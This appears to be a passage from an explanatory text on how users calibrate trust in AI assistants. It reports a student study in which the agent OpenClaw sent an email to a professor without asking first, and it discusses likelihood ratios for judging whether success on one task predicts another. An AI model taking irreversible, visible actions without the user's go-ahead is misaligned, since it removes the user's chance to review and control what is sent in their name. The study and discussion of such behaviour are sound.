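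In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer-science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
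| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged having told it to do so once the email was written. Choosing the wrong assignment file would have been more serious, but the students could check OpenClaw's choice before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when they can't undo an action and others can see it.

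Students also thought OpenClaw did worst on the email, so worse performance could explain some of the drop in trust. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways and that they can't identify which difference mattered most. A better test would keep the email the same and vary only whether the agent asked before sending it.

If students did the tasks in the order listed, their trust returned to roughly its earlier level right after the email, so the loss of trust seems to have been specific to that kind of action. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry a general sense of an agent's competence between tasks but decide separately how much freedom to give it. They cite research by Biswas and colleagues in which people's early experience with a multi-purpose AI shaped what they expected of it on later tasks.

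In Lee and See's terms, the quality of the email concerns performance, while sending it without asking also concerns process. An agent's long record of good drafts is evidence that its next draft will be good, but not that it will wait for permission before sending it.

### When one task is a sound guide to another

The test used earlier for hedges also works here. To learn about task B from a success on task A, a user needs to know the

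likelihood ratio = chance of success on A if the assistant is good at B / chance of success on A if it is bad at B

In the example with the expert and the novice, the ratio for a hard question is 4 (0.8 / 0.2). That may be reasonable for people, because someone who can explain drug metabolism can usually add up doses too. The patient mistakenly assumed that the same ratio applied to the assistant.

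The ratio is most likely to be high when two tasks need the same knowledge and go wrong for the same reasons. Correct answers about several common antidepressants are decent evidence that the assistant will be right about another common antidepressant. They are weaker evidence about a drug approved last month, which the assistant may have little information about, and weaker still about arithmetic. Questions that look equally hard to a person may not be similar in these ways.

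How well a model answers one question is an imperfect guide to how well it will answer another, even when the two are very similar. Llama-2 got only one of the two football problems right, and GPT-5's omissions changed when Lee, Simon and colleagues repeated their questions. A single success is therefore weak evidence even about the same task, and a user needs to see several in a row.

Users also need to know that the successes were real. They can check this on tasks with visible results, such as code, but they may then apply the confidence they gain to other tasks. A programmer whose assistant has written working code for months has good evidence about its code. If they ask the same assistant whether a software licence lets their company sell its product, they have hardly any evidence that the answer is right. If it is wrong, they may not find out until the licence holder complains.
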